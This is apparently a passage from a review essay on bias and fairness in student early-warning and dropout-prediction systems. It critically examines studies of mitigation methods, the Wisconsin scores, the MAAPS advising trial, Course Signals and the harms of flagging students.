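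The improvement may be smaller in practice. The before-and-after comparison shows the best method for each attribute, chosen after the results were known. The inputs also include each student's average score and total clicks, which a college has in full only after the course ends. The fairness measure is ambiguous too. Opoku and colleagues want models to find struggling students equally often in every group, but they define sensitivity, the rate their main measure compares, as the share of passing students whom the model identifies. If the measure follows that definition, it compares how often passing students are wrongly flagged, and a model could do well on it while missing more of one group's struggling students.

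In *Unbias me!*, Rzepka, Fernsel and colleagues (2023) tried five ways to reduce bias in the three models that predict when pupils will abandon a spelling exercise. They counted a gap of more than 5 points as unfair.

| Fix | Gender | Parents' education | First language | Books at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gender from the inputs | Little change | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Remove an input correlated with gender | Little change | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
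| Add synthetic pupils to the smaller group | Little change | Some improvement | Worse | Worse |
| Train a separate model for each group | Large improvement | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Try other model settings | Some improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement | Much worse |

Separate models removed every gender gap above 5 points without any loss of accuracy, but they did harm when pupils were grouped in other ways. The models for pupils whose parents had not finished high school, and for those whose first language was not German, were less accurate than the models for the other pupils. Sample size probably explains the difference, because the website had first language and family background only for pupils who answered its survey, so a separate model for a small group had far less training data.

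Changing the settings narrowed the gaps for parents' education and first language, but the neural network's accuracy fell from 87 percent to under 80 in both cases. Some of the narrowing may be luck, because Rzepka and colleagues had many combinations of settings to choose from, 180 for the decision tree alone, and the fairest of many noisy results tends to look fairer than it is. None of the adjustments worked for books at home, and adding synthetic pupils widened one model's gap in wrong flags late in a session from about 10 points to 33. The researchers adjusted for one characteristic at a time, and acknowledge that a working system would have to be fair to all the groups at once.

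In *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, presented at the 2026 educational data mining conference, Lin and Stinar reported on four methods meant to reduce unfairness by changing the data. They predicted who would pass in four small datasets and measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to pass. Each cell below gives the AUC of a random forest, then the absolute gap in percentage points.

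| Method | Harvard physics (714 students) | Portuguese (649) | School mathematics (395) | College courses (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63, 5 | 0.63, 9 | 0.58, 27 | 0.77, 3 |
| Reweighting | 0.70, 6 | 0.63, 1 | 0.61, 4 | 0.60, 4 |
| Synthetic students, balanced by outcome | 0.68, 5 | 0.65, 14 | 0.63, 32 | 0.51, 23 |
| Synthetic students, balanced by outcome and gender | 0.71, 7 | 0.58, 10 | 0.64, 24 | 0.53, 3 |
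| Disparate impact remover | 0.89, 4 | 0.55, 7 | 0.44, 2 | 0.79, 5 |

Reweighting worked best in mathematics, where the gap was largest. It cut the gap from 27 points to 4 and slightly raised AUC. The disparate impact remover cut the gap to 2 points, but its AUC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, so the smaller gap is not useful. On the physics data the same method raised AUC from 0.63 to 0.89, which is hard to believe because it only blurs the inputs. Lin and Stinar write that all four methods reduced bias in mathematics. That is true of the ratio between the two shares, but balancing by outcome alone widened the difference between them from 27 points to 32. The smallest dataset has 58 women, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise.

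They also measured how far each method moved the inputs from their original values, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the work needed to turn one distribution into another. The amount of change had no clear relation to the amount of bias removed, so a college cannot judge an adjustment by how much it alters the records. Reweighting appeared to change the data most, even though they describe it as leaving every value unchanged. Perhaps the software applied the weights by repeating some students and dropping others.

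### When fairness is cheap and when it is expensive

Developers of these methods often report that making predictions fairer reduces accuracy only slightly. Pham and colleagues claim that their method has a minimal effect on accuracy. It predicts each non-sensitive input from all the sensitive attributes at once and subtracts the predictable part. Three of their seven datasets are about income, reoffending and credit. The only education data in their main comparison are the records of 395 Portuguese pupils. For these pupils, the gap between groups in favorable predictions rose from 7.1 to 7.6 points after the adjustment, although the ratio between them improved.

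Overall accuracy also changes little when predictions get worse for a small group. About 10 percent of the students in the Open University comparison have a declared disability. A method could make wrong predictions for ten more of every hundred disabled students and lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

Some adjustments really are cheap, and Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give a formula for when. They take the best possible predictor that uses a given set of inputs and require its average prediction to be equal in two groups. The smallest possible increase in mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) is

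p₀ p₁ Δ² / R²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of all students, Δ is the gap in average predictions before the adjustment, and R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the inputs explain. R² ranges from 0, when the inputs are of little or no use for predicting a student's group, to 1, when they identify it exactly.

In the invented college, p₀p₁ is 5/6 × 1/6, or 0.139. Suppose the model's average prediction differs by 20 points between A and B. If the inputs include the student's group, R² is 1 and equalizing the averages adds 0.0056 to the model's error. If the inputs explain only a tenth of the variation in group membership, it adds 0.056. Giving every student the same score of 33 percent has an error of 0.222, and a decent model might reduce that to 0.142. Equalizing the averages would then erase 7 percent of that improvement in the first case and about 70 percent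 in the second.

A model that uses group membership as an input can lower all of group B's scores by the same amount and keep its ranking within each group. A model without that input has to lower the scores of everyone whose record resembles a typical record from B, such as students with weak earlier grades. Those records best predict dropping out, so removing group membership from the inputs, which many colleges regard as the cautious choice, can increase the accuracy lost in a later correction.

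Removing the gap reduces accuracy when the same information separates the groups and predicts the outcome. If the inputs contain no information about group, the predictions have no gap to remove. Hounzinhin and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which they controlled how much of the information did both. With no overlap, removing the gap did not reduce accuracy. With complete overlap, it eliminated 1.10 of the 1.12 units of variation that the best model could predict, and nearly as much when the inputs explained only 1 percent of group membership.

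This also helps explain why published results disagree. In Yu and colleagues' study, the four sensitive attributes explained almost none of the variation in who dropped out, so a model performed just as well without them. For the Portuguese mathematics pupils in Kim and Kim's study, the adjustment also removed earlier grades, and the typical error doubled.

### What a tutor loses when the gap disappears

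Hounzinhin and colleagues focus mainly on tutoring software, which uses a model's representation of each student to choose the next exercise. A common remedy for bias is to find the direction in the model's internal state that separates two groups and erase it. They did this with models of three datasets, including the mathematics platform Eedi, where pupils eligible for financial support scored 8.5 points lower than the others. The original model predicted roughly that gap, but after the erasure it predicted almost none, even though the gap in the pupils' answers had not changed.

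Erasure also made the forecasts worse. On the Open University data, the error was 1.5 to 1.7 times the original in weeks when a new score came in. It was 60 to 96 times the original in the other weeks, but that figure means little, because in those weeks the original model only had to repeat the last score.

The effect of erasure also depends on where in the model it happens. In a neural network that predicts the next answer, clearing the group signal from the internal state left most of the gap in place, since the output also depends on the skill that the next question tests. Correcting the predictions directly removed the gap but added 0.021 to the squared error on average. This error goes in one direction for each group, and the predictions are now too high for the pupils who are behind. As a result, a tutor that offers hints when the predicted chance of success is low gives these pupils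 fewer hints. One that aims for a fixed level of difficulty sets them exercises that are too hard, and one that stops practice at a mastery threshold stops too early.

Their simulated tutor gives a more constructive result. They prove for a single step that moving a fixed amount of help from one group to the other cannot narrow the predicted gap unless one group's predicted knowledge falls, which they call levelling down. Narrowing the gap without levelling down takes extra help for the group that is behind. In the simulation, a simple top-up for that group did as well as their more elaborate controller, and the amount of help available mattered more than whether the group signal was erased.

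No real pupils used this tutor. In one of the three datasets, the groups are schools sorted by their later results, so that part tests the mechanism rather than a social difference. The argument also assumes that the recorded gap is real. If instructors grade one group unfairly, as Baker and colleagues suspect happened in the course Wolff and colleagues studied, a model that predicts equal grades may describe the students better than the records do. The case against erasing a gap is therefore strongest when a computer marks the answers, as on Eedi, and weaker when the outcome depends on someone's judgment.

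### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

The fullest test on college students is the September 2026 study by McConvey and colleagues. They tried six adjustments on a research copy of an Ontario college's system, without looking inside the copy or retraining it, to put themselves in the college's position. Five of the adjustments used only the scores, the students' groups and, where necessary, past outcomes. The sixth also used the college's student records. The test covered 42,138 first-semester students, 24,400 of them domestic and 17,738 international.

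Before any fairness adjustment, the model had an AUC of 0.863 and flagged 24 percent of domestic students and 8 percent of international students. The published error rates imply that about 34 percent of domestic students and 16 percent of international students failed, left or transferred, so a difference in flag rates is expected. The model missed 44 percent of the domestic students who had one of these outcomes and 56 percent of the international students who did. Part of that gap came from calibrating the scores, which widened it from 4 points to more than 12, a larger effect than most of the fairness methods had.

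The researchers ran each method separately for age, gender and residency. The table gives the results for residency.

| Adjustment | Predictions changed | Domestic flagged | Domestic missed | International flagged | International missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24% | 44% | 8% | 56% |
| One tuned cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 942 | 21% | 50% | 8% | 56% |
| A separate score correction for each group (decoupled classifiers) | 0 | 24% | 44% | 8% | 56% |
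| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" (MBS) | 76 | 24% | 44% | 9% | 55% |
| Relabeling uncertain cases by group (reject option) | 1,141 | 29% | 38% | 8% | 58% |
| Correcting predictions judged biased (bias mitigation post-processing) | 706 | 24% | 44% | 4% | 77% |
| Separate cut-offs for equal shares (GBCP) | 15,485 | 53% | 16% | 56% | 9% |

The reject option method applies to students whose predicted chance of success is between 40 and 60 percent. It marks those in the disadvantaged group as on track and the others as at risk. Bias mitigation post-processing trains a simple stand-in model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, then corrects the predictions that look most biased against the disadvantaged group.

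Both methods require the disadvantaged group to be specified, and the researchers' code chose the smallest group. For residency, that meant international students, whose predicted success was already higher. All 706 changes made by the bias mitigation method were to international students, about 580 of whom went on to fail, leave or transfer. Twenty runs with different random starting points gave the same result.

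McConvey and colleagues describe this as favoring a group that was already advantaged. That is right if the benefit is a prediction of success, but if it is a call from an adviser, international students were worse off from the start because the system overlooked more of those who were struggling. Group size happened to identify the group that needed more attention, but the methods then gave that group less because they treat being flagged as a disadvantage.

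The researchers reran both methods with a different rule, which defined the disadvantaged group as the one with lower predicted success, here domestic students. Bias mitigation post-processing then changed nothing. The reject option gave the best result in the study, reducing the difference in the share flagged from 16 points to about 9. The share of struggling students it missed moved to 50 percent for domestic students and 46 percent for international students. By these rates, the system overlooked about 500 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer international ones, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The researchers treat this result mainly as proof that the group-size rule caused the earlier failure, but it also shows that a college can narrow a gap without changing the model if it is willing to decide which group's struggling students will be missed more often.

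Setting separate cut-offs to flag an equal share of each group came closest to statistical parity, but it flagged more than half of all students and wrongly flagged half of the international students who went on to succeed. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. The researchers assume that advisers can handle 8 to 25 percent of students being flagged.

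However, the method can aim for any share, and the researchers chose 50 percent. The college could instead have aimed to flag about 18 percent of each group, the share of students the unadjusted model flagged. Even then, if 34 percent of domestic students will not complete and the college flags only 18 percent of domestic students, it would miss at least 47 percent of those who will not complete, however good the model is. It would miss far fewer of the international students who will not complete.

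### Fairness theatre

The researchers use "fairness theatre" to describe cases where the fairness figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not mean deliberate deception, and they don't apply the term to methods that change almost nothing. Their clearest case is MBS for gender, which had to bring the wrongly flagged rates for men and women within 5 points of each other while meeting a minimum accuracy.

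| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged rate | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Missed rate | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| Share flagged | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |

The gap in wrong flags nearly vanished because the system flagged far fewer students, about 2,600 instead of 7,450. About 3,400 of the students it no longer flagged went on to fail, leave or transfer, yet accuracy fell only from 84 to 79 percent. The gap in missed rates also narrowed, from 15 points to 10, so a dashboard that showed only gaps between groups would have shown improvement on every measure. A college can guard against this by displaying each group's missed rate next to the gap.

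The term does not fit every result in the study, such as the rerun of the reject option. Several other adjustments had little effect. GetFair looks for one cut-off for all students, which can do little when the groups' outcomes differ. Decoupled classifiers changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. Of the 42 students of unknown gender, 18 succeeded, and the system wrongly flagged six of them. GetFair, the reject option and GBCP each reduced that to five but missed more of the 24 struggling students. MBS reduced it to zero but missed 16 of the 24. The group is too small to draw much from these differences. The researchers never ran a seventh method. Its published version handles only two groups, and they estimated that one comparison of domestic and international students would take months of computing.

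### What a college that buys its model can change

McConvey and colleagues blame procurement for much of this. Contracts typically forbid a college to inspect or alter the model, including how the supplier trained it and what it optimizes, and the supplier often does not know how the college uses the scores. A single college has little bargaining power in a concentrated market, and a right to audit is of limited use without staff who can carry it out. They recommend contracts that disclose who is in the training data, require regular audits that student representatives can see, set remedies for large gaps and give the college a right to have the model retrained. They also want student advisory boards with a say over which errors matter most.

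Their simulation gives colleges less control over the model than many have. Texas A&M had race removed from its Navigate model after press coverage. The Ontario college bought a general model-building platform, where a college's own analysts supply the records and choose the outcome to predict. They cannot choose the algorithm, but they could repeat or drop records to imitate reweighting, or stop counting a transfer as a failure. The colleges that can only adjust the scores are mainly those that buy complete platforms.

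The copy also limits what the study can show. It is the same type of model as the college's system and was trained on the same students, but the researchers had no figures on how many students the real system flags or how its scores differ between groups, so they cannot say how closely the two agree. They offer their error rates to give a sense of scale. They also wrote their own versions of all six methods, simplified some, and chose the group-size rule themselves, so a college using other software might avoid that mistake. The copy scored students only on arrival, whereas a working system can rescore them once grades come in.

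The 8 to 25 percent figure has the same weakness. It is the range of flag rates the copy produced. The researchers judged it consistent with what advisers can manage, but nobody measured how many students the college's advisers could see.

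## What happens to students after they are flagged

A flag helps a student only if an adviser has time to act on it and the meeting makes a difference. The share of a group's would-be dropouts that a college keeps is therefore a product of three shares:

share kept = share flagged × share of those whom an adviser sees × share of those who stay because of the meeting

An audit that compares missed rates between groups tests only the share flagged.

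In the invented college, the system flags 480 students, including 80 percent of the would-be dropouts in each group. Suppose advisers can see only 240 of the flagged students, chosen at random. Suppose also that a meeting persuades 20 percent of the would-be dropouts in group A to stay but only 10 percent in group B, perhaps because more students in B leave for lack of money.

| | Group A | Group B |
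|---|---|---|
| Would drop out without help | 300 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Of these, seen by an adviser | 120 | 40 |
| Of these, stay because of the meeting | 24 | 4 |
| Share of would-be dropouts kept | 8% | 4% |

The flags meet equalized odds exactly, and every flagged student is equally likely to get a meeting, but would-be dropouts in group A benefit twice as much as those in group B. The gap between the groups' dropout rates widens slightly, from 20 to 20.4 percentage points. An audit a year later would still find that the flags missed nearly equal shares of dropouts, 22 percent in A and 21 percent in B.

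The college could divide the appointments differently. If advisers saw about 157 students from A and 83 from B, they would keep 6.6 percent of the would-be dropouts in each group, but one or two fewer students overall. To keep as many students as possible, they would see nobody from B. It would be better to find help that works for B, such as a small grant, but the college would first have to measure how well its meetings work for each group.

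### Who gets help first

Staff often start with the students whose scores look worst, so a student's chance of getting help can depend on the exact score as well as the flag. For example, from 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a yearly estimate of each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, along with a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help the high-risk students first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students who received scores in eighth grade.

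The scores ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 percent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk ones. But the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and more so for white pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils had scores of around 35 percent and non-white pupils around 60 percent. A counselor who worked up from the lowest score would reach the white pupils first, although both groups faced the same risk. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern for pupils with and without disabilities, and for richer and poorer pupils. They could not tell whether this pattern had widened any gaps in graduation.

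Spending on more staff is often more useful than spending on better prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two in a mathematical model and finds that reaching more people does more good than predicting better, unless the predictions explain almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. As a rough illustration, advisers at the invented college could use a perfect model to spend all 240 meetings on students who would otherwise drop out, and they would keep 42 of them instead of 28. With the existing model and twice as many meetings, they would keep 56.

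Perdomo and colleagues question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knew about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Of the 11 percent of pupils the full model ranked most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent for the school-based model. They argue that help would benefit both groups about equally, since both had plenty of room to improve. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. A state could give those schools smaller classes or better facilities without labeling any pupil.

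The argument for targeting schools assumes that the same help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount, which nobody has shown. Targeting schools also neglects pupils who struggle at good schools. About 10 percent of pupils had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating under the full model but were not in the school-based model's high-risk group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that whole-school predictions would nevertheless suggest more practical ways to raise graduation rates. The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New York City. A single college has no districts to compare, but it could direct tutors to the courses that most students fail.

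### Whether Wisconsin's labels raised graduation rates

To estimate the effect of a label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils who score just below a cut-off with those just above it. The two groups are nearly identical, but only one gets the more serious label. If schools act on the labels and the help works, the group labelled high-risk should graduate more often than the group labelled moderate-risk. The researchers included only districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year.

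| Effect of a high-risk instead of a moderate-risk label on the chance of graduating on time | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Non-white pupils | +1.8 points | −7.0 to +10.7 |
| Pupils with free or cheaper lunches | +2.8 points | −5.0 to +10.6 |
| Girls | −0.1 points | −10 to +10 |

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The main comparison included only 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, and the estimate shrinks to 2.4 points when the researchers include pupils further from it.

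Perdomo and colleagues reasonably see no evidence that the effect differs between groups, but the intervals are so wide that large differences could exist. All three subgroup estimates are lower than the overall one, so the estimates for white pupils, richer pupils and boys must be higher. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 9 points for white pupils, compared with 1.8 for the rest. The difference could easily be chance, but this pattern would most worry a state that built the system to narrow racial gaps.

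The design also provides no evidence about pupils far below the cut-off, who may need the most help, or about which kind of help worked. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did.

### The MAAPS trial at eleven universities

The best evidence from colleges comes from a trial called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). In 2016, researchers randomly assigned more than 10,000 low-income or first-generation students at 11 large public universities in the United States to ordinary advising, either alone or with an extra program. In the program, an adviser with a small caseload, usually 150 students or fewer at first, reviewed students' degree plans and contacted them when an early warning system raised an alert. *MAAPS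 Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the results after six years.

| Students | Graduated, ordinary advising | Graduated, MAAPS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Georgia State, all students in the trial | 61% | 68% | +7 points |
| Georgia State, Black students | 55% | 70% | +15 points |
| Georgia State, other students | 68% | 69% | +1 point |

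Across the 11 universities, the program made no difference to graduation. At Georgia State, it closed a 13-point gap between Black students and others, and Black students gained significantly more than others in a statistical test. This is the clearest sign in this literature that the benefit of a warning and advising program can vary by group.

The graduation gain at Georgia State may be due to chance. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted any result with a p-value below 0.10 as significant, so they could expect about two false positives. They found two significant results, the Georgia State gain and a 5-point fall in the share of students at the University of California, Riverside, who had graduated or were still enrolled. The separate analysis of Black students was also a late addition. Still, the p-value for Black students' graduation gain was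 0.002, and Georgia State differed from the other universities in ways that make a real effect plausible. It already had centralized advising and good alert tools, and it continued the program after the others stopped at three years.

At other universities, students often had little contact with the program. Eight universities gave students a new adviser in addition to their existing one, and many students preferred the existing one. At four universities, between a third and half of the students in the program had not met their new adviser in person after two years. The averages include these students, because researchers in a randomized trial compare everyone they assigned to each group. The trial therefore estimates the effect of a typical large university trying to run such a program, which may be smaller than the effect the program could have.

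The reason Black students at Georgia State gained more is less clear. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students got more of the program, and the records partly support this. Over four years, Black students averaged 23.3 interactions with their advisers, and other students averaged 21.2. Two extra interactions seem too few to explain why Black students gained 15 points and other students gained 1. Other students also had less ground to make up.

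The trial tested the alerts and advisers as a package, so it can't separate their effects. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used logs of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State to look for the advisers' contribution. It tested whether the actions advisers chose, such as suggesting a schedule change or career counseling, were related to students' later results after accounting for everything in the administrative records. If so, advisers were probably using information the software didn't have. The researchers estimate that two out of three actions may have drawn on such information, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't prove the actions helped. They also didn't have the trial's risk scores, so they couldn't check whether the alerts were equally accurate for Black students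 and others.

### Course Signals and other disputed gains

Purdue University reported that Course Signals, its early system of red, yellow and green signals, led students to seek more help, lowered the share of D and F grades, and improved retention. The retention claim led to a well-known dispute in learning analytics. Downes, a commentator on online learning, describes how Mike Caulfield examined Purdue's claim that taking two courses with the software raised graduation rates by 21 percent. Students who leave early have little chance to take two such courses, so those who do are mostly students who would have stayed anyway.

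An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 students each take one course a term, a random half of all courses use the software, and the software does nothing. After the first term, 200 students leave.

| Courses taken with the software | Students | Still enrolled in the second term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 67% |
| One | 500 | 80% |
| Two | 200 | 100% |

Software with no effect appears to raise retention by 33 points. Alfred Essa reached the same conclusion with a simulation, and Caulfield found that the retention gain had disappeared two years later. This criticism does not apply directly to the fall in D and F grades, which needs to be tested separately. Downes and Dutta both recount the dispute, which concerned the average student, but neither gives effects by group.

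Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias, because it credits a treatment for the time a person had to survive to receive it. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* reports that AI-guided support reduced course failures among high-risk students and raised their grades. To try to avoid the error, the researchers matched students who got support with similar students who did not, using risk scores that change over time. This is much better than Purdue's comparison, but students were not randomly assigned to support, so those who accepted it may have been more motivated in ways the scores don't measure.

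*From prediction to impact* (Dawson, Jovanović and colleagues, 2017) evaluates a pilot program from 2012 to 2014 and shows how much the choice of method can matter. A model identified 1,868 of 11,160 students as at risk, and these students received early learning support. Common statistical methods showed a small positive link between the support and retention. A mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between individuals or groups that the other inputs do not capture, showed no effect. But it explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the data, which is suspiciously high for something as hard to predict as retention. A model that fits so closely leaves little variation for the support to explain, so its result is weak evidence either of no effect or of a positive one. The published summary gives no results by group.

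Two randomized trials in England tested whether a phone call adds anything to a written message. TASO, a center that studies how to widen access to higher education, commissioned them at Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. Both universities flagged students who seemed disengaged from their studies, sent all of them a message about support, and called a random half. Neither trial found a measurable difference in later engagement. At Nottingham Trent, where the trial ran from October to December 2022, TASO reports that the call's estimated effects were zero or slightly negative. Because every flagged student got a message, the trials do not show whether being flagged is better than being left alone.

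Trials in American high schools have been only slightly more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one by Faria and colleagues with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or very low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that course failures also fell in that trial. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

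Of these evaluations, only the MAAPS trial and the Wisconsin study have known effects by group. Only the Wisconsin researchers also checked how accurate the scores were for the same groups, and their estimates are too imprecise to show whether more accurate scores led to more benefit.

### Harms that accuracy measures miss

A flag can also hurt a student, and an accuracy audit may count the harm as a success. Suppose that in the invented college, being flagged discourages 14 of group A's 140 wrongly flagged students, and they drop out. The auditor then counts them as correctly predicted dropouts. Group A's rate of wrongly flagged students falls from 20 to 18 percent, and its rate of missed dropouts falls from 20 to 19 percent. Dutta warns of the same kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a poor prediction leads staff to give a student less support.

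How likely this is depends on who sees the score. Course Signals showed students their own color, while students at Georgia State could not see their risk level. A student can still guess the reason for an unexpected call. McConvey and colleagues present a composite scene in which a wrongly flagged first-generation student takes the flag to mean that the college thinks she does not belong. They borrow the term "algorithmic stigmatization" from Andalibi and colleagues for the stress and stigma of unnecessary help. The concern is reasonable, but none of the evaluations above measured stigma.

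These studies also did not record what teachers or advisers expected of flagged students. The Wisconsin results offer some indirect evidence. If a high-risk label had lowered teachers' expectations enough to outweigh any extra help, students with the label would have graduated less often. The best estimate is that they graduated more often, but the interval includes a small net harm overall and a large one for girls.

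Steering is the harm for which researchers have at least some data. Georgia State's advisers saw risk levels in Navigate, whose scores assume that a student keeps the same major, so an adviser could easily read a high score as a reason to suggest an easier major. Rossman and colleagues checked for this at Georgia State in spring 2020 and found that 16 percent of Black students were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as among other students. That is reassuring, but it isn't a direct test, because if a larger share of Black students had started out in those majors, equal shares later would mean that more of them had left. Comparing Black students in the program with Black students outside it would give a clearer answer, because assignment to the program was random.

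Several MAAPS universities blocked students from registering for courses until they had met their adviser, which raised the number of meetings. Engagement data can also have consequences unrelated to advice. At Sheffield Hallam, according to TASO (2024), staff also refer international students on sponsored visas to the university's compliance team, as immigration rules require. Two students with equally low engagement and equally accurate flags can therefore face very different risks, because the one on a sponsored visa may lose the right to stay in the country.

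Students have few ways to challenge a score. McConvey and colleagues point out that students cannot see or contest errors in their scores, and that their colleges often cannot explain the scores either, because the vendor controls the model. Students who are wrongly flagged can at least tell the adviser who calls that they are fine, but struggling students the model misses don't know that a score exists and have no decision to appeal.

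### What students have said

Surveys of students in the MAAPS trial were positive. In 2019, students in the program rated their overall satisfaction with advising at 4.1, compared with 3.7 for the others, and felt better supported. Black students at Georgia State rated their experience about the same as other respondents there. But only 7.9 percent of students answered that year, and women and students with high grades were more likely to respond. Students who resent a call from an adviser are probably also less likely to fill in a survey about it. The published questions cover advising in general, so they don't show how students felt about being flagged by a computer.

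In *Ethical concerns and suggested mitigation strategies related to student-facing learning analytics dashboards*, Havinen, Dang and Rousi reviewed 11 papers on dashboards that show students their own data. Students in these studies wanted to keep some data private, especially their social media activity and demographic details. Some worried that classmates could recognize them in comparison charts. In one study, students feared that predictions would steer them and limit what they explored. Other papers describe students feeling constant pressure from watching their own progress, or feeling that they no longer controlled their education. A poor forecast may discourage weaker students, and a good one may lead stronger students to relax.

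The review combines studies of students' views with papers that argue from principle, and it does not estimate how common each concern is. It is good evidence that some students have these concerns, but it can't show whether the concerns are more common among the groups that systems flag most often. Havinen and colleagues suggest letting students choose which predictions they see. That would reduce the pressure on students who look at a dashboard but do little for those whose scores go only to an adviser.

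### Legal duties

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, lists four educational uses of AI as high-risk: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Admissions predictions clearly count, and tutoring software that chooses a student's next exercise probably does too. The list does not mention early warning systems, so their status may depend on whether predicting that a student will fail counts as evaluating learning outcomes. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile individuals, as a personal dropout score almost certainly does. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight, and colleges must tell students when such a system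 helps to make decisions about them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed these duties until 2 December 2027.

Since 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required colleges to tell students what data they collect and why. It also lets people contest significant decisions that are fully automated, but that right will usually not cover an early warning system in which an adviser decides whom to call.

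*Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) describes a report by the US advocacy group Student Defense, in which college leaders and researchers raise concerns about bias, privacy and wrong guidance from AI in student services. Student Defense advises colleges to ask, before adopting a product, what problem it would solve and who is accountable for it. This is advice to colleges, so a student could not use it to challenge a score.
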